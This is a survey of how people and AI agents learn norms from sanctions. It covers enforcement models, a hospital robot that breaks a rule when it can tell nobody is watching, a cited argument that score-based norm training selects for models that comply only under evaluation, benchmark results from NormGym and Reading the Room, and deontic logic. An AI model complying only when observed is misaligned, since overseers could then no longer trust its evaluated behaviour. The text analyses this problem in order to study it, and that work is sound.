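Here $u(s,a)$ is what action $a$ is worth to the agent in situation $s$, leaving sanctions aside. The classifier $C(s,a)$ is 1 if the group accepts the action and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the size of the penalty, and $q(s)$ is the probability that somebody detects the violation and punishes it. In NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, $q$ is always 1.

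If breaking the rule gains the agent $g$ points, it breaks the rule whenever

$$g > qP.$$

Suppose a hospital bars delivery robots from a ward, and a robot would gain 4 points by cutting through it. The penalty is 10 points. If staff catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is 5 points and the robot goes round. If they catch 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 3 points and it cuts through. At a detection rate of 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be at least 400 points to deter the robot. When the ward is empty at night, no penalty is large enough, because nobody is there to catch the violation.

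Better sensors can make such a robot comply less often. Suppose staff are in the ward half the time and always notice a robot when they are there. A robot that cannot tell whether they are present would gain 4 points by cutting through, but the expected penalty is 5, so it always goes round. A robot that can tell cuts through whenever they are away. Compliance falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although the rule, the penalty and the staff's habits are unchanged.

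*Norms at a Price (2026)* makes a similar argument about AI models in general. It holds that developers who teach norms by scoring behaviour select for models that comply when being evaluated. For the most important prohibitions, it recommends removing the forbidden options from the system, as a locked door would in the hospital example. It recommends relying on the model's dispositions and on oversight where the rule is less clear-cut.

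### Obeying when nobody is watching

People often obey rules without any prospect of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions travellers who tip on foreign trips and people who return lost wallets. A traveller who will never return to a city seems to have no reason to expect a sanction from a waiter there.

In Abbink's experiment, some raters judged a version of the game in which nobody could punish, and they too found it inappropriate to give nothing. Horne and Mollborn could say that this group had a norm, but Axelrod could not, because nobody punished violations. The students' behaviour fits Axelrod's view better, since those who could not punish one another contributed almost nothing.

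Defenders of enforcement reply that people internalise norms and punish themselves. Coleman allowed for an internal system of sanctions, and a programmer can add one as a term $h$ for guilt:

$$g > qP + h.$$

If $h$ is 5, the robot goes round the empty ward, because cutting through would gain it 4 points and lose it 5 to guilt. It would still cut through for a gain of 6, so this kind of guilt is another penalty to weigh against the gain, which will not satisfy philosophers who distinguish obligations from fines.

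*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring intrinsic motivation by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. An engineer could test a robot this way by varying the chance of detection and seeing whether its behaviour changes. By the same test, the proposers in Bicchieri and Chavez's ultimatum game had internalised fairness only weakly, since many took the larger share when responders could not tell that they had chosen it.

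The reply also weakens the definition, because if guilt counts as a sanction, someone who feels guilty about not brushing their teeth has a norm that no group enforces. A defender could require that the guilt come from earlier enforcement by a group, but then observers would have to know a person's history to tell whether the person was following a norm.

### Why pointless rules might be useful

If enforcement can sustain almost any rule, many rules may serve no direct purpose. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if a person who follows it gives no direct material benefit to anyone else. They stress that such rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

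Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, but on nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. All but one of the men use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill. The exception makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

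Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules show people whether their group still enforces its rules. They simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punished violations while the rest never did. In each interaction, a potential offender obeyed only if the bystander was a punisher. The victim gained 1 point if an important rule was obeyed and lost 1 point if it was broken, but neither gained nor lost points under a silly rule. Agents could leave the group at any time, and staying was worthwhile only if more than half of its members were punishers.

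The agents had to estimate that share from experience. Suppose it is 60 per cent in a group. If an agent's belief rests on the equivalent of 50 observations, seeing one bystander who does not punish lowers its estimate only from 0.60 to 0.59. If its belief rests on the equivalent of two observations, the same encounter lowers the estimate to 0.40. A few unlucky encounters could then make the agent leave a group worth staying in. Silly rules let it observe more bystanders without risking anything important.

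When agents had little confidence in their beliefs about the group and signalling that they were punishers barely reduced their payoffs, about 75 per cent of groups with nine silly interactions for every important one survived for 250 time steps, keeping 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when they survived. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, agents did better to leave, and groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. When agents already had reliable beliefs about the group, silly rules only reduced payoffs, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse.

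These results depend on the assumption that the same agents enforce both kinds of rule. If the men who mock bright feathers would ignore a theft, their mockery is not evidence of whether property is safe. The agents also never decide whether to punish, so the model does not address the second-order problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility that large numbers of artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, could weaken a human group's norms by ignoring its silly rules. People would then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules.

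### Learning to punish in a field of berries

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that had to learn both to punish and to comply. The agents started with no knowledge of their world and learned by trial and error from images. A later version of the study was published in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

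The agents moved around a grid collecting berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a berry of that colour, all further berries became worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it hard to work out which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

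Köster and colleagues compared a world without taboos, a world with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a world with taboos on both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry. When an agent broke a taboo, the other agents saw it change colour. An agent that then hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The taboo on the poisonous berry helped the agents because a punishment worth almost nine berries soon after the offence is easier to learn from than a delayed illness. Adding the silly taboo made them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues attribute this to more practice at punishing. If agents ate all colours equally often, one berry in 24 would mark them as violators under the poisonous-berry taboo alone and one in 12 under both taboos, so they would have about twice as many chances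 to learn to punish.

The 15-point bounty removes the second-order problem by giving agents a net gain for punishing. The environment also supplied the rules. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and private individuals enforced it. Practice may help today's language models less, because their training text already includes a great deal about taboos.

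People can also come to believe that an action is forbidden without seeing anyone enforce the rule. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed lessons along a chain. Those at the start learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. Later teachers increasingly left out the reasons and gave orders such as "Don't eat the purple berries!" By the fourth generation, participants inferred that the action was forbidden and that people who did it would be punished.

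### Sanctions as information

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues developed a broader theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and revised it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). Under the revised theory, behaviour is normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and generic if it applies among strangers in a large group. The five flatmates' rule about the bathroom would therefore be a local convention and not a norm.

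The theory models a person as something like a language model that predicts what a person of that kind would do in the present situation and then does it. A sanction against action $a$ is information $s$ that makes the action less likely in context $c$:

$$p(a \mid c, s) < p(a \mid c).$$

If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister doesn't hear you and loses nothing, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. A formula that only subtracts points from violators leaves out this effect. *Punish and Voice* gives some support to the idea that sanctions inform people, since punishment in its experiment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm.

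The theory can also explain why people obey when alone. On this view, repetition turns a rule that people have to recall into an automatic habit, as if it had moved from a language model's prompt into its weights. A hospital robot that worked this way might go round the empty ward because it predicts that a hospital robot would do so. But its prediction also depends on the ward being empty. If the robot learned from records of staff who took shortcuts at night, it would predict that it should cut through.

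Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational choice theories, which have to assume both that people maximise something and what they maximise. In an online discussion, Leibo said that conventions, norms and institutions cause personal values, so a modeller should not treat values as free parameters. The claim to simplicity is doubtful, however, because the theory replaces a few assumptions about preferences with the billions of parameters that a language model learns from human writing.

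Evidence from neuroscience also suggests that sanctions work partly as rewards and punishments. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes studies in which people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but say that pattern completion can explain those effects too. That makes it hard to think of an observation that would favour one theory over the other.

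Their formal definition of a sanction is also too broad. They describe a sanction as conveying approval or disapproval, but their formula requires only that information from other people make an action less likely. If a neighbour tells you the bakery is shut, you become less likely to go, but nobody has disapproved of your going.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to keep established norms and that newcomers adopt them. They expect newcomers to learn by observing sanctions, but in *Reading the Room*, language models given only a memory of past interactions largely failed to learn a group's rules.

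## How AI agents learn a norm from sanctions

Newcomers to a group usually have to learn its rules without being given a list. Researchers use the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces and to act on them.

Suppose a robot starts work in a café with three doors, and nobody tells it that customers must not leave by the left one. To learn this rule, the robot has to watch what people do and notice when somebody disapproves. Disapproval can be hard to recognise. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) point out in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* that drivers honk both to rebuke one another and to warn of danger.

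The robot must then attribute the sanction to the right act. If people glare at a man in a green shirt as he leaves by the left door, they may object to the door, to the cup he left on the table or to his walking in front of someone. If the robot decides they object to the door, it still has to work out the rule. "Nobody may use the left door", "everyone must use the right door" and "people in green may not use the left door" all fit what it saw. Finally, it has to apply the rule in new situations, for example when the left door is nearest or in a branch with a different layout.

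Recognising a familiar norm is much easier. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models short stories about norms such as keeping one's place in a line, and asked whether anyone had broken the norm or scolded the offender. On the written stories, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL scored above 96 per cent. However, GPT-4o had also written the stories, and the training data for all five models surely included text about queues. The café robot cannot rely on knowledge from training if its café has an unusual rule.

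### One sanction and a hundred compliant customers

Bayesian inference specifies how much each observation should change the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot has ruled out all but two rules, which it considers equally likely. Rule L forbids leaving by the left door, and rule B forbids leaving by the bottom door. Under either rule, 88 per cent of customers leave by the right door, 10 per cent by the other permitted door and 2 per cent by the forbidden one. People sanction 90 per cent of violations and 1 per cent of permitted departures, the latter by mistake or for some unrelated reason.

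The robot multiplies its earlier belief in each rule $r$ by the probability of what it has just seen if that rule holds:

$$P(r \mid a, \omega) \;\propto\; P(\omega \mid a, r)\,P(a \mid r)\,P(r).$$

Here $a$ is the door the customer used, and $\omega$ is 1 if somebody sanctioned the customer and 0 otherwise. Starting each time from a 50 per cent belief in L, the robot gets these results:

| What the robot sees | Probability under L | Probability under B | New belief in L |
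|---|---|---|---|
| Right door, no sanction | 0.871 | 0.871 | 50% |
| Left door, sanction | 0.018 | 0.001 | 95% |
| Left door, no sanction | 0.002 | 0.099 | 2% |
| Bottom door, no sanction | 0.099 | 0.002 | 98% |

A robot usually learns little from compliant acts because every plausible rule permits most of them. For example, seeing a hundred customers leave by the right door doesn't help the robot tell which rule holds, because both rules allow it. A single sanction at the left door nearly settles the question, but an unsanctioned departure by the left or bottom door is even more informative, since one of the two rules forbids it.

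An agent that learns a norm from violations may have to wait a long time to see one. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) warns that learning this way is difficult, and perhaps impossible, where agents largely comply.

### Learning from behaviour alone

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that update their beliefs in this way but never see a sanction. Their formula therefore has only the terms $P(a \mid r)$ and $P(r)$. To estimate $P(a \mid r)$, an agent works out how good each action would be for the agent it is observing if the rule held, and assumes that better actions are more likely. It also assumes that all the others know and share one set of norms. If someone walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, the agent takes this as evidence of a rule against picking them, because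 someone acting only out of self-interest would probably have eaten them.

An agent that ignores sanctions can only treat a violation as evidence against a rule. In the café, seeing a customer leave by the left door would lower the robot's belief in L from 50 to 17 per cent, because the robot would ignore the glares that should have raised it to 95 per cent.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated orchard beside a river, where pollution slows the growth of the apples. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms and had to identify those norms among 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn by trial and error have needed millions. Its confidence in one norm, a farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner, reached only 0.4. Paying was hard because the farmer had to run after the cleaner, and the newcomer often inferred from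 the missing payments that the obligation did not exist.

The newcomer also believed in many norms that did not exist. By the end it had accepted 83 per cent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, a level the cleaner never let it reach. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, such as a duty that begins at a slightly different level of pollution. The newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately, so behaviour that one norm fully explained still counted as evidence for its near-duplicates.

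Three learning agents that initially knew no norms came to agree on some by watching one another. Each tried out rules it thought might hold, and the others took this behavior as evidence for those rules. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Human groups can convince themselves that a norm exists in a similar way, but these agents had a built-in preference for complying with norms, so they made their mistaken beliefs true by acting on them.

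### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents that learn a norm from sanctions. Whenever one agent was in range to hit another with a punishing beam, a public record stored what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Not firing counted as approval. Each agent trained a permissibility classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish in a given scene. The agent then received a small reward for punishing when its classifier predicted that the group would punish, and a larger penalty for punishing otherwise.

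In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Everyone gains if the group concentrates on one colour, but each agent would rather eat while the others plant. With the classifier, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and agents earned more than without it. The number of punishments hardly changed, so the gain came from how the agents used punishment.

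The colour a group settled on depended on what its agents happened to do early on. If they planted blue at first and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. The group could then settle on blue even though no agent preferred it.

In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the gains collapsed unless Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after a fixed time. One possible reason is that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the record contained no new examples of it, and the classifiers stopped classifying it as disapproved of. In the same game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record.

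The games also made it easy to tell what each agent had been doing, even from a single image, because an agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey after eating. In a café, by contrast, a customer's appearance does not show whether they have used the wrong door.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

NormGym, a November 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses 50 arbitrary norms in four families so that a language model cannot rely on norms it has read about. The newcomer sees everything in its grid world except the norm. It earns 10 points for each of two goals, such as ordering at a counter and then leaving. Its reward is $R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega$, where the penalty $\lambda$ is 20 points, so a single violation cancels the points from both goals.

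The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with scripted agents. A red X marks any agent that breaks the norm. One of the scripted agents doesn't know the norm, which guarantees some violations to learn from. At each step the newcomer writes down what it believes the norm to be. Li and colleagues then freeze that belief and test the newcomer in new episodes, where the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a single violation. The percentages for the café were:

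| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100 |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 88 |
| Allocation | 11 | Customers must fill seats from left to right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 67 |
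| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 88 |

Opus 5 was the best language model tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 24.0 per cent, and none of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3 per cent. Opus 5 still reached 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar layouts, so most of what it had learned transferred to them.

The models mainly had trouble discovering the norms. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. A planning program that knew the norm scored 100 per cent. Without the norm, the same program reached every goal but always broke the norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, which gave about four attempts per norm, and the human score counts only the best attempt at each. This score establishes, as intended, that people can solve the tasks.

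Agents learned very little from penalties alone. Li and colleagues also trained neural networks from scratch by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. With no penalties for violations or collisions, the networks completed nearly all their tasks in the café but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, task completion fell to 16 per cent or less, and on about 55 per cent of their steps the networks chose to wait, which an agent can always do to avoid sanctions without knowing which moves draw them.

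### Ignoring other people's sanctions

The language models' beliefs improved during the first 50 steps and then changed little, although violations continued. The models learned most from sanctions on their own moves, less from sanctions on other agents, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another social group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but kept the belief until it was sanctioned for a move of its own. By the calculation in the café example, one or two of those unpunished moves should have been enough for it to drop the belief.

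The human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own. Agents have some reason to give their own sanctions extra weight, since they know what they were trying to do, but that cannot justify ignoring 173 counterexamples.

The models also invented rules. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules in its stated belief, and 43 per cent of its rules had no basis in the real norm. For one queueing norm, it correctly described the bend in the queue but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. It may still have scored well because avoiding an area unnecessarily usually adds only a detour. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including those it had stated itself.

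Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing ability to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 norms and testing it on 17 others. Training it to judge other agents' moves raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but its joint success in the full test stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose its own raised joint success to 13.7 per cent, but its beliefs still hardly changed when it saw others comply or incur sanctions. A larger model might benefit more.

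### When the sanction is silence

The sanction in *Reading the Room*, from October 2026, carries less information than NormGym's red X, which identifies the offender and the moment of the offence. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, debates difficult exam questions with two other language models. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include adding a lightning-bolt emoji, writing fewer than 30 words and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Seeing the others' reasoning improves the newcomer's answers, so it has an incentive to learn the norm.

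With only a memory of the last ten debates, newcomers answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly and rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match transcripts of the other agents' conversations.
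- Infer + Edit states a rule in words and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met silence.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61.4 per cent of the time on average, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the language model it used, scoring 63.3 per cent with Gemma 4 31B and 5.9 per cent with Qwen3 8B. In a test on six norms, having the Theory of Mind module also guess what the others thought of the newcomer raised its score only from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent.

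Some of the failures may be errors in carrying out a norm rather than in learning it. For example, a model can learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Newcomers followed norms that required a small insertion about 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact number of words or paragraphs only 17 per cent of the time.

### Habits that nobody enforces

The researchers then gave individual background agents habits unrelated to the norm, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Nobody sanctioned a newcomer for omitting them. Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation. Children do it too, often because they take an adult's odd action to be a norm, but they copy less when copying has a downside.

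The models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. One module's stated rule correctly required the lightning bolt, but it also required stars, "side" and the invented word "velmish". Counting how many agents showed each behavior could have helped, since every background agent followed the norm and only individual agents had each habit.

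The researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that a newcomer who copied them would have less room for its answer and for the norm. The models did not become more selective about what they copied, and the lack of room cut both accuracy and norm-following by more than 50 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model.

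*Reading the Room* concludes that language models imitate without discerning what a group enforces. That conclusion is too strong for Direct Edit, because its prompt tells the model to match the patterns in the transcripts, which include the habits. Contrastive and Theory of Mind provide better evidence, because their prompts ask for the norm itself, yet both still copied many habits, though fewer than Direct Edit.

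NormGym gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the background agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. But the test used only norms the model had already mastered, and the sanctions were easy to see.

### Copying and testing

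An agent that copies what others do is learning a descriptive norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes earlier methods that use frequencies to separate descriptive norms from those that agents explicitly reinforce. But if everybody adds both a star and a lightning bolt, an agent can't tell from frequencies which of the two the group enforces. It has to see how the group responds when somebody leaves one out.

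A newcomer can identify the norm by choosing which features to include in its own messages. Suppose it suspects four features (the bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish") and knows that the group enforces exactly one of them. It can first send a message with only the bolt and the star. If the others reply, the group enforces one of those two, and a message with only the bolt will show which. If they don't reply, the group enforces "side" or "velmish", and a message with only "side" will show which. Two messages are always enough, however often the others use all four features.

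An agent can test for a norm by breaking it to see who objects. In a debate, this risks only a "No response." In the café, it means walking out by the left door, and in a hospital it could mean driving through a ward full of patients. Where a violation would do real harm, an agent should instead learn from sanctions on others, which the models in NormGym did badly.

### Less orderly communities

The benchmarks NormGym and *Reading the Room* each place one newcomer in a community whose norm never changes. The other agents in NormGym follow scripts, while those in *Reading the Room* already know the norm and comply with it. In both benchmarks, every violation draws an immediate sanction.

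Real groups sanction violations less consistently. People objected aloud to only about a fifth of the intrusions into the New York lines that Milgram studied. If café customers sanctioned 20 per cent of violations instead of 90, one sanction at the left door would raise the robot's belief in L to 80 per cent instead of 95. An unsanctioned departure by that door would lower it to 14 per cent instead of 2. The robot would therefore need several observations to learn as much as it could from one at the 90 per cent rate.

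The agents would probably have more trouble with a change of norm. The models in NormGym largely stopped revising their beliefs after 50 steps. So if the café closed the right door to customers at step 100 and opened the left, many might keep following the old rule until they received sanctions themselves.

When a group has several newcomers, there may be no settled norm for them to discover. The learners in the orchard agreed on useless rules by watching one another, and the berry planters could settle on a colour that none of them wanted. A benchmark that scores a newcomer against a fixed hidden rule cannot assess groups like these, because the newcomers' own mistakes help determine what the rule becomes.

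## Norms as obligations and reasons

The café robot can learn from angry looks that customers must not leave by the left door. Many philosophers and lawyers would say that it has learned only a fact about the customers. They use "norm" in the strictest prescriptive sense, to mean something that gives people a reason to comply whether or not others comply or object. Such a norm is hard to program because no record of what people do or punish can establish what they ought to do.

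### Prescriptions and their parts

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished three main kinds of norm. Rules, such as those of chess or grammar, determine which moves or sentences are correct. Prescriptions are commands, permissions and prohibitions that one party issues to another, as a state issues traffic laws. Directives state what a person must do to reach a goal, for example that they must heat a hut to make it habitable. Von Wright placed customs, moral principles and ideals somewhere between these. "Keep right" could be a prescription from the state or a directive for people who want to avoid a crash. Unlike the directive, the prescription applies to drivers whether or not they want to avoid a crash.

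Von Wright divided a prescription into six parts. A day-care centre that wants parents to arrive on time might issue this one:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Character | Obligation |
| Content | Collecting one's child |
| Condition of application | The child is at the centre that day |
| Authority | The manager |
| Subject | The parents |
| Occasion | Every working day, by 4 p.m. |

He thought every prescription also has an announcement and a sanction, though not as components. A permissibility classifier with a penalty covers the content, the condition and the sanction, but not the authority. An agent with only these cannot determine whether the person who posted the notice had the right to do so.

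The same words can issue a norm or report one. A police officer who says "You may not park here" may be forbidding it, while a passer-by who says the same thing is describing the local regulations. The passer-by's statement is true or false depending on whether such a regulation exists, but the officer's order is neither, though it may be unwise or unlawful. Software needs the same distinction, because an agent that believes a community forbids leaving by the left door still needs a further rule or goal before that belief affects what it does.

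### Hart and Raz on following a rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that someone who only observes behaviour will miss how people use rules as reasons. An observer who watches a junction for long enough can treat a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, much as we treat dark clouds as a sign of rain. The drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart called this the internal point of view. He also distinguished obligation from pressure. A man threatened by a gunman is obliged to hand over his money but has no obligation to do so. Similarly, an agent that avoids an act only because it expects a penalty is responding to pressure, not to an obligation.

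Hart still tied social rules to practice, holding that a rule exists only where most members of a group behave in a certain way and take the internal point of view towards it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a vegetarian can claim that everyone has a duty not to kill animals for food, while knowing that most people see nothing wrong with doing so. Hart later accepted that his account covers only conventional rules, which people follow partly because others do, so any duty of the kind the vegetarian claims would need a different basis.

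According to Joseph Raz, a former student of Hart's, people ordinarily weigh their reasons and act on the stronger ones. He argued in 1975 that a binding rule also gives them an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a soldier who accepts an order stops acting on his own view of whether the task is worth doing.

The delivery robot that a hospital bars from a ward shows why this might matter. Suppose a programmer gives the rule a weight of 100 points. The robot will cut through the ward whenever the time saved is worth more than 100 points. If the weight is 1,000, the robot will stay outside even when going in would rescue a patient, which is worth 500 points. If time savings can exceed 500 points, no single weight prevents every shortcut and still allows the rescue. An exclusionary rule can do both, because it removes time from the calculation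 but keeps the patient's safety. Some critics of Raz reply that people simply give rules a great deal of weight, but that does not work in this case. The programmer still has to decide which reasons the rule excludes, however, and Raz's theory does not specify them.

### Rules that create facts

Some norms apply to facts that exist only because of other rules. The philosopher John Searle called such rules constitutive and gave their form as "X counts as Y in context C". In the Melbourne ticket lines, one person's presence counted as holding up to four places. Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of leaving a shop with an item without paying for it, which counts as stealing unless the person is the manager.

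The law forbids "speeding", but a robot's sensors detect a speed of 62 and a sign reading 50. The robot therefore needs constitutive rules, which define what counts as speeding. Many disputes about norms are about such rules. For example, two people can agree that nobody may jump a queue but disagree about whether a coat on a chair counts as a place in it.

### The operators of deontic logic

Deontic logic, which von Wright founded in its modern form in 1951, studies what follows from statements about duty and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists other notions that belong to the field, such as the optional and the supererogatory (what goes beyond the call of duty). Most systems start from one operator, $O$ for "it ought to be that", and define permission $P$ and prohibition $F$ from it:

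$$P p \leftrightarrow \neg O \neg p, \qquad F p \leftrightarrow O \neg p.$$

An act is forbidden if there is an obligation to refrain from it, and permissible otherwise. If parents must arrive by four, arriving later is forbidden.

Under the first definition, anything that no rule forbids is permitted. This is a problem when the rules are incomplete. For example, a hospital whose rules were written before drones existed has not agreed to let people fly them through its wards. Von Wright therefore distinguished weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which someone has to grant.

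The standard system adds two principles. Nobody can have an obligation to do something and also an obligation not to do it. And if $p$ ought to be the case, and it ought to be that $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ ought to be the case. Logicians usually interpret $Op$ as meaning that $p$ is true in every ideal world, a world in which everyone does what they ought to do. This has an odd consequence that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross noticed in 1941. If someone ought to post a letter, it follows that they ought to post it or burn it, since anyone who posts it has done one of the two. A program that treated every derived obligation as a goal could therefore achieve this one by burning the letter.

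### Chisholm's puzzle

Ideal worlds are little help to someone who has already done wrong. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after a breach of some other obligation. One example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) is that if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that the standard system cannot handle such obligations, using four statements:

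1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. If $g$ means that Jones goes and $t$ that he tells them, the most literal translation is

$$Og, \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O\neg t, \qquad \neg g.$$

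The first two formulas imply $Ot$, and the last two imply $O\neg t$. So Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which contradicts the first principle of the standard system.

Other translations avoid the contradiction but make some of the statements redundant, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of such systems. If the third statement becomes $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$, it follows from the first, because "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is trivially true in every world where he goes. $Ot$ also still follows, so Jones ought to announce a visit that he is not making. If the second statement becomes $g \to Ot$ instead, it follows from the fourth, because in this logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true. By the same rule, it is true that if Jones goes, he ought to burn his neighbours' house down. With both changes, two statements are redundant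 and nothing follows about what Jones ought to tell anyone.

One family of solutions introduces conditional obligation as a basic notion. $O(q \mid p)$ means that $q$ is true in the best of the worlds in which $p$ is true. Suppose we rank Jones's options from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home after telling them he would come.

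In the best world, he goes, so $Og$ holds. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so $O(t \mid g)$ holds. In the best world where he stays at home, he tells them nothing, so $O(\neg t \mid \neg g)$ holds. These obligations are consistent, and none follows from the others.

A program still has to work out what Jones ought to do now. In the best world he tells them, so $Ot$ holds unconditionally. If the program may drop the condition from $O(\neg t \mid \neg g)$ once it learns that Jones is staying at home, it derives $O\neg t$, and the contradiction returns. Some logicians make the obligations depend on time. While Jones can still go, he ought to go and tell them, and once it is too late to go, he ought to say nothing.

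But Jones has to phone before he sets out, and at that point he may already know that he won't go, even though he still could. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to phone. An agent that can predict its own behaviour has the same problem. If it ignores its predictions, it will make promises that it expects to break. If it relies on them, it can escape the duty to phone by predicting that it will stay at home.

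### Exceptions and breaches

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been broken, are easy to confuse with exceptions. In the 1990s Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed a set of regulations for holiday cottages. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white, and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence has broken no rule, while an inland owner who puts up a white fence has still broken the first rule, though a brown fence would have been worse. A program that always lets the more specific rule override the more general one will treat white fences as legal everywhere.

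A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. Alcaraz represents exceptions as arguments that attack one another. Suppose the norm is that vehicles must not stop on the road. "This vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm, and "there is a parking space nearby" attacks the argument about taxis. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats these steps. If there is a space nearby, the program rejects the taxi argument and the norm applies. Otherwise, it rejects the norm and the taxi may stop.

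The arguments come from "avatars", which are stored models of interested parties such as the taxi company and the police. When two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, a ranking of the parties settles the conflict. Somebody has to choose that ranking, and their choice may affect the outcome more than the logic does.

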